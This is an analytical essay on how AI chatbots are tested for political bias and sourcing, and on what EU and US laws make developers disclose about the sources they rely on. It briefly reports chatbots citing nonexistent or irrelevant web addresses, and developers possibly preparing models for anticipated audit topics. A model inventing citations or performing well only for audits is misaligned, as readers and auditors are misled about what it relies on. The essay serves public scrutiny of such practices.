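Anthropic applied the method on a larger scale in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), and released the prompts and code. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, such as requests to argue for each party's healthcare policy, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade whether the two replies were equal in depth and quality. The grader rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as the grader, its grades matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 92 percent of pairs, while human raters agreed with one another on 85 percent. Anthropic has since reported the measure in system cards for newer models.

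OpenAI had published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* a month earlier. It wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, approaching each topic from five positions that ranged from heatedly liberal to heatedly conservative. A version of GPT-5 scored each answer for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own and covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than its earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias.

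Forum AI, by contrast, found that almost a quarter of the answers in its own test failed on neutrality, and that ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right. Both results can be true, because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics. OpenAI also left web search out of its evaluation, so its result doesn't show which sources ChatGPT chooses.

Grok's results better illustrate what the developers' tests can miss. Grok 4 was nearly the most even-handed model in Anthropic's test, yet Forum AI found that a later Grok's failures leaned right four times as often as left. The difference in version may explain some of this gap. But Anthropic mainly compared how well a model helps each side. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still slant its answer to a plain question.

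Equal treatment also doesn't show that the answers are true. A model that invents one statistic for each side would pass a symmetry test. A model that explains why vaccines don't cause autism, but declines to write that they do, would fail a strict one even though it is accurate. Auditors avoid this problem by choosing topics on which both positions are reasonable, which requires them to judge beforehand which positions are reasonable. Unequal treatment does suggest a lean. Post-training may have introduced it or failed to remove it, but a system prompt could also produce it.

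Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority described different imaginary voters to four chatbots and asked which party suited each one. It checked the answers against the party positions in two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 percent. Some other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs exactly.

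If the profiles had been spread evenly over a dozen parties, any two should have led about a sixth of the time, so errors in the voting aids are unlikely to explain the result. The cause is harder to establish, but both parties attracted heavy news coverage, which could have influenced the models through their training text or search.

### Opening the links

The sources a model cites are the closest visible sign of what it relies on for facts. In one of the largest multi-country tests of AI news answers, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists check sourcing, among other things. Staff at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The journalists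 then graded about 2,700 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* recounts a study that found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of AI answers, a major inaccuracy in 20 percent, and missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31 percent. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers. When asked about bird flu, Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

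A BBC journalist is well placed to notice when an answer distorts a BBC report. But broadcasters want credit and traffic for their work, so they might be stricter about attribution than a reader would be. The 45 percent figure also includes matters of judgement, such as whether an answer gave enough context, so it isn't an error rate. The products were improving, at least by the BBC's standards. Sims, in *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*, reports that the share of answers with serious problems has fallen from 51 to 37 percent since the BBC's first study in February 2025.

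Just Facts asked each model to list the web addresses behind its answers and received 419. Of these, 104 led to pages that did not exist and 77 to pages that did not answer the question. Only 46 percent were real and valid, although the models had answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. The models must often have got the answer somewhere other than the page they cited. A model asked for a link may guess a plausible one after answering, and even a valid link doesn't prove that the model used that page.

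Good sources don't guarantee accurate answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality in Forum AI's audit but still made errors in 41 percent of its answers. When asked "What form of government does the United States have?", Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid. That is a strange source for the question, but citing it doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. Forum AI found that 35 percent of answers about foreign policy cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet.

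A model's sources can lean politically as a group even when each is credible. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models with web search cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard rated nearly 99 percent of the sources generally credible, but the mix leaned left. These results don't show whether post-training taught the models to prefer those outlets, whether the search engine ranked them higher, or whether the outlets publish more fact checks.

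An auditor has to change a source to learn whether it affects a model's answers. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, can test this when it publishes an article. Since February 2026, it has asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about the claims it is checking just before publication, which gives it a baseline for measuring the article's effect. If a wrong answer becomes right soon afterwards and cites the article, the article probably caused the change. Other outlets may debunk the same claim that day, so to be more certain, Full Fact would need to compare the results with answers about similar claims on which it had not published. The method also measures the effect of search far more than that of training, because a model can retrieve an article within hours but can learn from it only when the developer trains the model again.

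### Every audit has a fact anchor of its own

The broadcasters had their own journalists grade the answers, Just Facts used its own research, and Forum AI used its panel. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly used their own models. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard helped write 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and supplied the documents used to determine the correct answers. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. In the Stanford study, PolitiFact supplied the verdicts that counted as correct, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with PolitiFact. It also supplied the summaries that sharply raised the models' scores when researchers gave them to the models.

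Anyone who distrusts a model because of the facts and sources it relies on can distrust an audit for the same reason, and then distrust whoever checks the auditor. Fox News, for example, criticised chatbots for leaving out its report on a Senate candidate's old Reddit posts. By its own account, its evidence was one query to each chatbot. A reader who thinks the report was minor will see the omission as good editing rather than bias.

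For many questions this regress ends quickly. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the real deadline was a week earlier. Democrats and Republicans can both accept the state's published date because the state sets the deadline. No agency can decide in the same way how many American children go hungry. Just Facts asked what portion of households with children have a child who goes hungry through poverty "on an average day", and put the answer at 0.19 percent, citing the US Department of Agriculture. All four models chose the right option. The share over a whole year would be higher, and an advocate for food aid might reasonably have asked for that figure instead. The accuracy score doesn't show that Just Facts chose to ask about a day rather than a year.

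Publishing the answer key lets critics find such choices. Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale*, which tests how well models identify the sources quoted in news stories, links to all 646 reference labels along with the prompts, outputs and scoring code. But a public key may end up in training data, as Jordanov suspects has happened to AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with human verdicts that has been online since 2023. Many of Just Facts' questions were already on its website, and Grok and Claude both cited Just Facts in their answers. A model that finds the auditor's page will score well without judging the evidence. An auditor can limit this by publishing part of the key immediately and the remaining answers after it stops using those questions.

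Preregistration, which means fixing the questions and analysis before seeing results, stops an auditor from dropping questions that gave unwelcome results. Just Facts deserves credit for preregistering its study, but preregistration doesn't correct errors in the answer key. Four outside academics reviewed the study and all approved it, and one added that the left-wing bias of most models "is real". A reviewer who expected the opposite result would have had more reason to look for faulty questions.

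Graders from opposing camps could fill that role. Forum AI recruits experts from both parties, but its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that independence of mind matters more than equal numbers, and that experts protect their reputations by judging fairly. *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* says that Forum AI also revises its criteria with the experts until their judgements are consistent. This removes vague criteria, but it may also remove cases on which a Republican and a Democrat would still disagree after careful thought, and readers of the final score would not learn how many there were. Forum AI adds that its experts' judgements can be used as training material. If developers trained models on them, the panel would help determine what the models treat as fact while also grading them, and scores might rise only because the models had learned the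 panel's views.

Graders with opposing views will not always agree. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) comments that left and right in the United States increasingly differ over basic facts, so no neutral chatbot can satisfy everyone. An auditor can still let each camp challenge the answer key before the test begins, score the unchallenged questions first and report the challenged ones separately. If critics had successfully disputed the three answer keys in the second row of the table above, Just Facts could have reported ChatGPT's gap as 15 to 19 points, depending on whose key one accepts. Deleting the disputed questions, as Google's team did when it revised SimpleQA, would be simpler, but it would hide cases such as the crime question.

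## What must developers disclose, and who may check it?

Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot should prefer the FBI's crime figures. The rule might sit in the guidelines for its raters, in the reference answers its automated grader uses, or in the ranking of its search results. No law in force in the European Union or California specifically requires the company to publish it. Regulators can ask for parts of it in confidence, and summaries of training data may hint at it. From January 2027, researchers in Europe will also have a legal route to some of the data inside ChatGPT. (US federal procurement rules add some disclosure duties, but only for companies that sell models to government agencies.)

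### What the AI Act makes developers write down

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulators can see much more than the public can. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, a branch of the European Commission, or to national authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists the contents, which include training methods and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers must also state what they designed the model to optimise for and where the training, testing and validation data came from. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk, they must add their evaluation criteria and describe any fine-tuning.

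A regulator could place the FBI rule under several of these headings. A reward model is part of what the developer optimises for, and a set of reference answers is testing data. But the Act requires a description, and a developer might comply by writing that trained raters compared answers for accuracy under written guidelines. The Commission could then use its separate power to request further information, if it knew what to ask for. The documentation mostly doesn't cover how search results are ranked, because ranking isn't part of training the model.

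The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, covers the raters' work a little more directly. The Commission published it in July 2025 with a standard form on which developers describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the methods and resources they used to label it. Developers don't have to include the rater guidelines themselves, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing what they write on the form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

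Developers give the public a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". Developers name large public datasets, state whether they used licensed or private data, and list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. The summary covers pretraining and fine-tuning data, but not documents that a model only retrieves while answering.

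A reader could therefore learn that a developer scraped both the FBI's and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' websites, but not which one its raters trusted. The list may also be too long to be of much use, since a crawl of 5 million domains would produce 500,000 names. This makes more sense given the summary's intended readers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as its example of people with a legitimate interest in the summary. A novelist can use a list of domains to check whether a company copied her website, but the list is of little use to someone who thinks the chatbot gives wrong answers about crime.

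The summary is more useful for tracing responsibility from one company to the next. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model reports only the content it used for the modification. In its template, the European Commission (2025) also asks the company to link to the original model's summary if one exists. If a business fine-tuned an open model on 10,000 answers about crime, readers could see that those answers came from the business, not the model's original developer.

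Developers that continue training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change. But adding the FBI rule to a system prompt doesn't change the training content, so the summary would stay the same.

### California's training-data law and xAI's objection

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used to train it. The summary has 12 items, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Developers must describe the types of labels in any labeled data and explain how and why they cleaned or modified the data. The law defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning.

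On paper, these items cover more of post-training than the EU's public summary does, but a developer could probably comply by writing "preference labels from human raters." That phrase would be accurate whether the raters were criminologists who consulted both official series or contractors who trusted the first search result. The law does not require developers to publish rater guidelines, reward models, reference answers or source rankings. It also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

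xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the sources, size and processing of its datasets are trade secrets, so forced publication would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague to follow. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle contain trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the danger in general terms and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. The decision did not end the case.

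The trade-secret argument has some force for unusual datasets, since a rival who learned of a valuable source could buy it. It is weak for most fact anchors. For example, both US crime series are free, and a competitor gains almost nothing by learning which one xAI prefers. xAI also published its instruction to Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased.

The First Amendment's limits on compelled speech could be a bigger obstacle to any future law on fact anchors. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against another California law, which required large platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought that the law made companies express opinions on contested subjects. A list of datasets is more factual, but a law that made a developer explain why it trusts one newspaper more than another would look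 more like the one the court rejected. A law that required developers to disclose which rule they use, but not to explain it, would probably have a better chance in court.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The EU's other route to a developer's sources is the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a "very large online search engine" and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function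 in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes it to cover only the search function, not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, find no such separation in the decision. They compare the decision with Snapchat's designation. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, which if anything favours Stan's narrower reading. They also argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess its risks along with those of search.

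The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, can be read either way. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and claims powers to investigate the functions behind it "and, where applicable, any related system". If ChatGPT searches the web before answering the crime question, the designation clearly covers the ranking that put the FBI above the victim survey. If it answers from memory, nobody yet knows whether the same duties apply, even though the user may see an identical sentence.

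OpenAI's first new duty is to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches features likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks listed in Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) include harm to elections, civic discourse, public health and fundamental rights, such as the freedom and pluralism of the media. OpenAI must consider how its algorithms and "data related practices" contribute to these risks, and must keep the supporting documents for three years. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

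A chatbot that gave millions of voters the same one-sided crime figure before an election might pose a systemic risk, while one wrong figure hardly would. OpenAI first judges which of these it is facing, and must then adopt reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks it has identified, with regard for freedom of expression. If a company doesn't see its choice of crime data series as a risk, its assessment won't mention that choice and could still look thorough.

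### An auditor that grades against the client's own standard

OpenAI's second duty is to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the company to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. The auditing firm must not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the previous 12 months, and it can't audit the company for more than 10 years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Its opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't "positive", the company has a month to adopt a plan in response to the auditor's recommendations, which it may reject if it gives reasons.

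These powers are strong, but they serve only to establish whether a company has complied with the DSA. The law doesn't define good sourcing, so someone has to supply a benchmark. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that platforms wrote some of the benchmarks used in the first audits, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* explains that the final EU rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could replace management's criteria with their own, though auditors can still comment on management's criteria.

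OpenAI could, for example, set a benchmark that 95 percent of ChatGPT's answers about elections should link to a reputable website. An auditor who found that 96 percent did could then issue a positive opinion. The auditor would not have to check whether the linked pages support the answers, or come mostly from one side of politics, unless OpenAI had included that in the benchmark. A good auditor would mention this gap in a comment. But OpenAI chooses and pays the auditor, and *Diverse auditing ecosystem for algorithmic risks*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, warns of "audit capture", in which firms please clients to keep lucrative contracts. AlgorithmWatch adds that the large accounting firms often lack expertise in human rights.

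The rules partly address the problem of expertise. The audit regulation on EUR-Lex allows a provider to hire several auditing organisations or a consortium, and allows auditors to subcontract specialists who meet the same independence conditions. An audit of ChatGPT could therefore include a statistician who knows both crime series, but only if OpenAI wanted one or its auditor insisted.

Companies must publish their risk assessments and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit, as the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* sets out, and may remove confidential information. For the first platforms, designated in April 2023, that deadline came 19 months later. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first reports would be due around the end of March 2028. A search company can change its ranking many times in 19 months, so the reports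 may describe a system that is no longer in use.

### Two ways in for researchers, and one for regulators

Researchers have a better chance than auditors of asking the question they care about. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, works with the Commission on ChatGPT because OpenAI has its EU base in Ireland. Its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes two routes to data. One lets researchers who meet certain conditions get data that are already publicly accessible on the service. This works well for a social network, but most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so there will be much less to collect.

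By the other route, a researcher asks the regulator for "vetted" status for a particular project. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator agrees, it sends OpenAI a request for the data. OpenAI then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

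A researcher could ask for the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for 10,000 anonymised questions about crime, and the order in which its search system ranked them. OpenAI might reply that the ranking scores are secret and offer only the order. That would be enough to show how often an official source came first and whether the model cited it. But the project would have to be connected to a systemic risk in the EU. Answers about crime and migration before a German election would probably qualify, but answers about American crime might not.

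AlgorithmWatch already has vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above its search results, harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that some platforms alluded in meetings to possible legal action against researchers and nonprofits. Platforms have also restricted access to their data to stop rival AI companies from training on it, and a researcher's tool for collecting posts can look much like a rival's.

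Regulators have the most direct power. Article 40, in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets the Commission or the Irish regulator make OpenAI explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems. The testing could include the reference answers OpenAI uses to score ChatGPT's search. The Commission may use this information only to check compliance and must take account of trade secrets, so the public may never see the explanation.

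The table gives a plain reading of what each duty reaches. No court has yet tested most of these boundaries.

| Duty | Rater guidelines | Reward model | Reference answers | Source ranking | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation | A description at most | Yes, as part of the training method | A description of test data | No | Regulators, on request |
| AI Act public summary | No | Its data, in outline | Only if used in training | No | Everyone |
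| California's AB 2013 | Only the types of label | Its data, in outline | In outline | No | Everyone |
| DSA risk assessment and audit | Only if the company or regulator treats them as relevant | The same | The same | Yes, where it affects a systemic risk | Regulators in full, everyone after redaction |
| DSA request from a regulator | Possibly, as part of a related system | Possibly | Yes, if used to test search | Yes | The Commission and the Irish regulator |
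| DSA request from a vetted researcher | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, for research on a systemic risk | The researcher, who must publish the findings |

A developer may have to document the same preference separately under the two EU laws. In Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, lawyers warn that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto the AI Act. If OpenAI told both its raters and its search engineers to favour the FBI, the instruction to raters would belong in the AI Act documentation and the instruction to engineers in the DSA risk assessment. An official who read only one of these documents could miss that the company had applied the same preference in both places.

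### American audit laws look for catastrophes

Legislators in the United States have concentrated on physical danger. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This requirement doesn't cover a chatbot's preference for one set of crime statistics over another, because that preference won't cause harm on that scale.

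SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in California in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. The organisations would have had to address cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, models that escape human control, and "malign persuasion". Only the last relates closely to a model's choice of facts. An auditor might use it to investigate a chatbot that deliberately deceived voters, but applying it to a developer that had honestly chosen the FBI's count would be hard to justify.

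AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way for people to report misconduct. A registered auditor could examine factual sourcing if a client or another law called for it, but the 2025 text did not require developers to have their sources audited. The register could still be useful later, because sourcing audits need honest auditors as much as safety audits do.

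### What developers disclose unprompted

Unless specifically required to, developers publish little about the data behind their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers' disclosure of 100 kinds of information in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The companies were least open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

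The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers had since changed some of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall exaggerates how much any one company reduced its disclosure. A high score also doesn't mean that a developer has published its fact anchors. A developer could earn points for disclosing the size of a dataset and the hardware it used without disclosing which encyclopaedia its graders trust. The first edition, in 2023, was more useful on this subject because it included an indicator for whether developers published their instructions to data workers. That was one of seven labour indicators, on which 10 companies earned about 17 percent of the available points.

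IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than its rivals and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may ask for such information before they buy. People who use a free chatbot have less bargaining power.

### Making a sourcing audit worth the trouble

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, and his colleagues, is the fullest recent proposal for auditing leading AI companies. It calls for outside experts to verify developers' claims about safety and security using deep access to information that isn't public. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors make time-limited checks and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the highest, they verify continuously, with methods strong enough to catch a company that is trying to deceive them. The scale was designed for safety but would also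 work for sourcing. An auditor can find that ChatGPT favours the FBI by questioning it from outside, and may find out why by also reading the rater guidelines.

Developers' usual objection to such access is that guidelines and grading criteria contain trade secrets. But an auditor can read a random sample in a secure room and publish only the kinds of preference found. Suppose a developer has thousands of grading criteria and 2 percent of them name a preferred source. If the auditor reads *n* criteria chosen at random, the chance of missing all of those is about 0.98^*n*, so reading 150 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list, because the calculation fails if the developer picks the sample.

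Gaming the audit is harder to prevent. Auditors can keep their questions secret, but a developer can guess that the topics will include crime, vaccines and elections, and prepare its model for them. Inside access also helps auditors detect this. If the developer wrote its criteria about crime a month before the audit, and they are much more careful than its criteria about housing or schools, the auditor has reason to ask about the timing.

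An auditor's independence depends mostly on who hires it. The DSA bans audit fees that depend on the result, but a company can still choose a more lenient firm the next year. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself. That would remove the commercial pressure, but it would also give the government more influence over the people who examine what chatbots say about it.

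This is a serious problem. An official who can demand an explanation of a ranking can also let the company know which ranking he would prefer. A government embarrassed by the victim survey might find auditors who think that only police records are reliable. Such pressure would be hard to prove because it requires no written order. The remedy is to publish regulators' requests and auditors' full reports, and to limit auditors to checking whether a developer follows the rule it has disclosed. If auditors leave the rule's merits to critics, they have much less power that a government could abuse. A developer could disclose a foolish rule and still pass the audit, but critics would then know about the rule and could attack it.

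An audit also needs consequences. Companies that break the DSA risk fines of up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, while the AI Act allows up to 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. Heavy fines for wrong answers would push developers to make their models avoid controversial topics. It would be better to punish developers for false statements about the rules their models follow, such as denying that a system prompt favours one source when it does.

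### A minimum disclosure for violent crime

Auditors can check a rule only if it is specific. The table shows a hypothetical entry for the question of whether US violent crime rose between 2020 and 2023, with an invented test result.

| Item | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Default answer | Report the FBI's count and the victim survey, with the direction of each |
| If the user wants one word | Reply that it depends on the measure, and name the two |
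| Editions used | The FBI's and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' reports for 2023, with the date of the last check |
| Reason | One source counts crime that police record, and the other counts crime that people say they suffered |
| Where the rule applies | Rater guidelines and reference answers; no rule in the search ranking or system prompt |
| Who decided | The responsible team, and any outside expert it consulted |
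| Latest test | 46 of 50 answers gave both measures, and 4 gave only the FBI's |
| Changes | The date, the old wording and the reason |

A developer already needs most of this information to manage its own training, though a small company might find it costly to keep hundreds of entries up to date. Such a company could start with the 50 topics that draw the most complaints from users or journalists. A developer that has no rule on a topic should say so, so that readers know the model's answer may reflect whatever text was most common in the training data.

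Outsiders could check the first two items by questioning the chatbot. To check the fifth, an auditor would need access to the system prompt and a random sample of the grading criteria. If the auditor found an instruction to use only the FBI's figures, that would show the developer had published a false statement about its product, and a regulator could act on it without ruling on whether crime rose.

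## Can the US government require AI models to be truthful and neutral?

A regulator can punish a developer for misdescribing the developer's own rules without deciding what is true. President Donald Trump's administration goes further and demands truthful and neutral models from the government's suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has also proposed treating some departures from accuracy as deception, including in chatbots that the government doesn't buy. US law gives the government much more freedom to choose what it buys than to control what a company's product tells the public.

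### What the government asks of its suppliers

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. One of his examples of such AI was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs unless users ask for those judgements or can readily see them.

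The truth-seeking principle works well for the question of whether US violent crime rose between 2020 and 2023. The FBI's count and the victim survey are both reliable but moved in different directions, so a model should report both. But the principle doesn't settle who decides which information is reliable. An agency that trusted only police records could argue that there was no contradiction to acknowledge.

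Neutrality is harder to apply. Trump's order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a dogma, and associates it with "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Some of these terms involve factual claims. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs and found that those with typically white names drew 50 percent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. A model that reports this result is accurate, but an official could accuse it of promoting the idea of systemic racism. A model that attributed every gap in pay to racism would go beyond the evidence. The order's list of disfavoured concepts doesn't help an official distinguish between these cases.

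Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), omits the order's reference to DEI from the neutrality principle. It requires agencies to write both principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire after two years unless the director renews them.

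| Level | What the agency requests | What it could reveal about the crime question |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | Acceptable use policy; summary documents on the model, system or data; user guides; a way to send feedback | Probably nothing |
| Enhanced: training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts on incomplete or contradictory information; types of output the vendor restricts | An instruction to prefer the FBI's count |
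| Enhanced: tests | Results and methods of bias tests; scores for accuracy and honesty | Whether the model handles conflicting evidence well in general |
| Enhanced: product controls | Tools for comparing outputs; features that make the model cite sources | Which crime series the model cites |
| Enhanced: changes by resellers | Any filters, system prompts or further training that a reseller added | Whether the preference came from the developer or the reseller |

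Agencies decide when they need the enhanced level. Vought suggests that models that serve the public may need more documentation. He also lets agencies ask about changes a vendor made to comply with any government other than the federal one, which would include Colorado's as well as China's. Agencies should, where practicable, avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Vought doesn't mention rater guidelines or reward models, though an agency could ask about both as training steps that affect accuracy.

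A vendor won't lose its contract over a single wrong answer. Vought tells agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under Trump's order, a vendor that loses a contract this way should also pay to remove the model. These are serious penalties for violating principles that two officials could interpret differently.

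Even opponents of the administration's wider plans see little constitutional problem with the purchasing rules. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a joint response by three digital rights groups to the FTC's proposal, concedes that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys, because a government can generally choose which speech to adopt as its own.

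The government can't use its money to control what suppliers say outside their government work. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal funds to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, an agency can insist on a neutral model for its own staff, but would have a much weaker case for making the supplier change the chatbot it sells to everyone else. A developer might change both anyway, because training one model that satisfies the government could cost less than maintaining two.

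The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, went further than Vought when it drafted a standard AI clause in March 2026. The draft would have let the government use a vendor's AI for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Read literally, the clause could have stopped a vendor from supplying a model that declines to give opinions on abortion, even though declining is a common way to stay neutral. GSA issued another draft in June, so the March wording shows what the agency first wanted rather than what vendors must now accept.

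### How the FTC turns bias into deception

On 11 December 2025, the day Vought issued his memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with a national policy. Congress had already declined to block those laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them from a bill (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

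The FTC responded on 1 July 2026, almost four months after that deadline, by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which both of its voting commissioners supported. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August.

The FTC begins its argument by quoting Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and similar language from OpenAI. It infers from such marketing that AI companies have implicitly promised "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints", and that users reasonably expect it.

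A company can break that promise by secretly steering its model towards another objective. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) gives the FTC's main example, a developer that trains its model to correct what it considers "historical injustices" in the facts. The developer overrides an accurate answer while still advertising accuracy. National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) lists other objectives that concern the FTC, including avoiding controversial topics and limiting legal risk.

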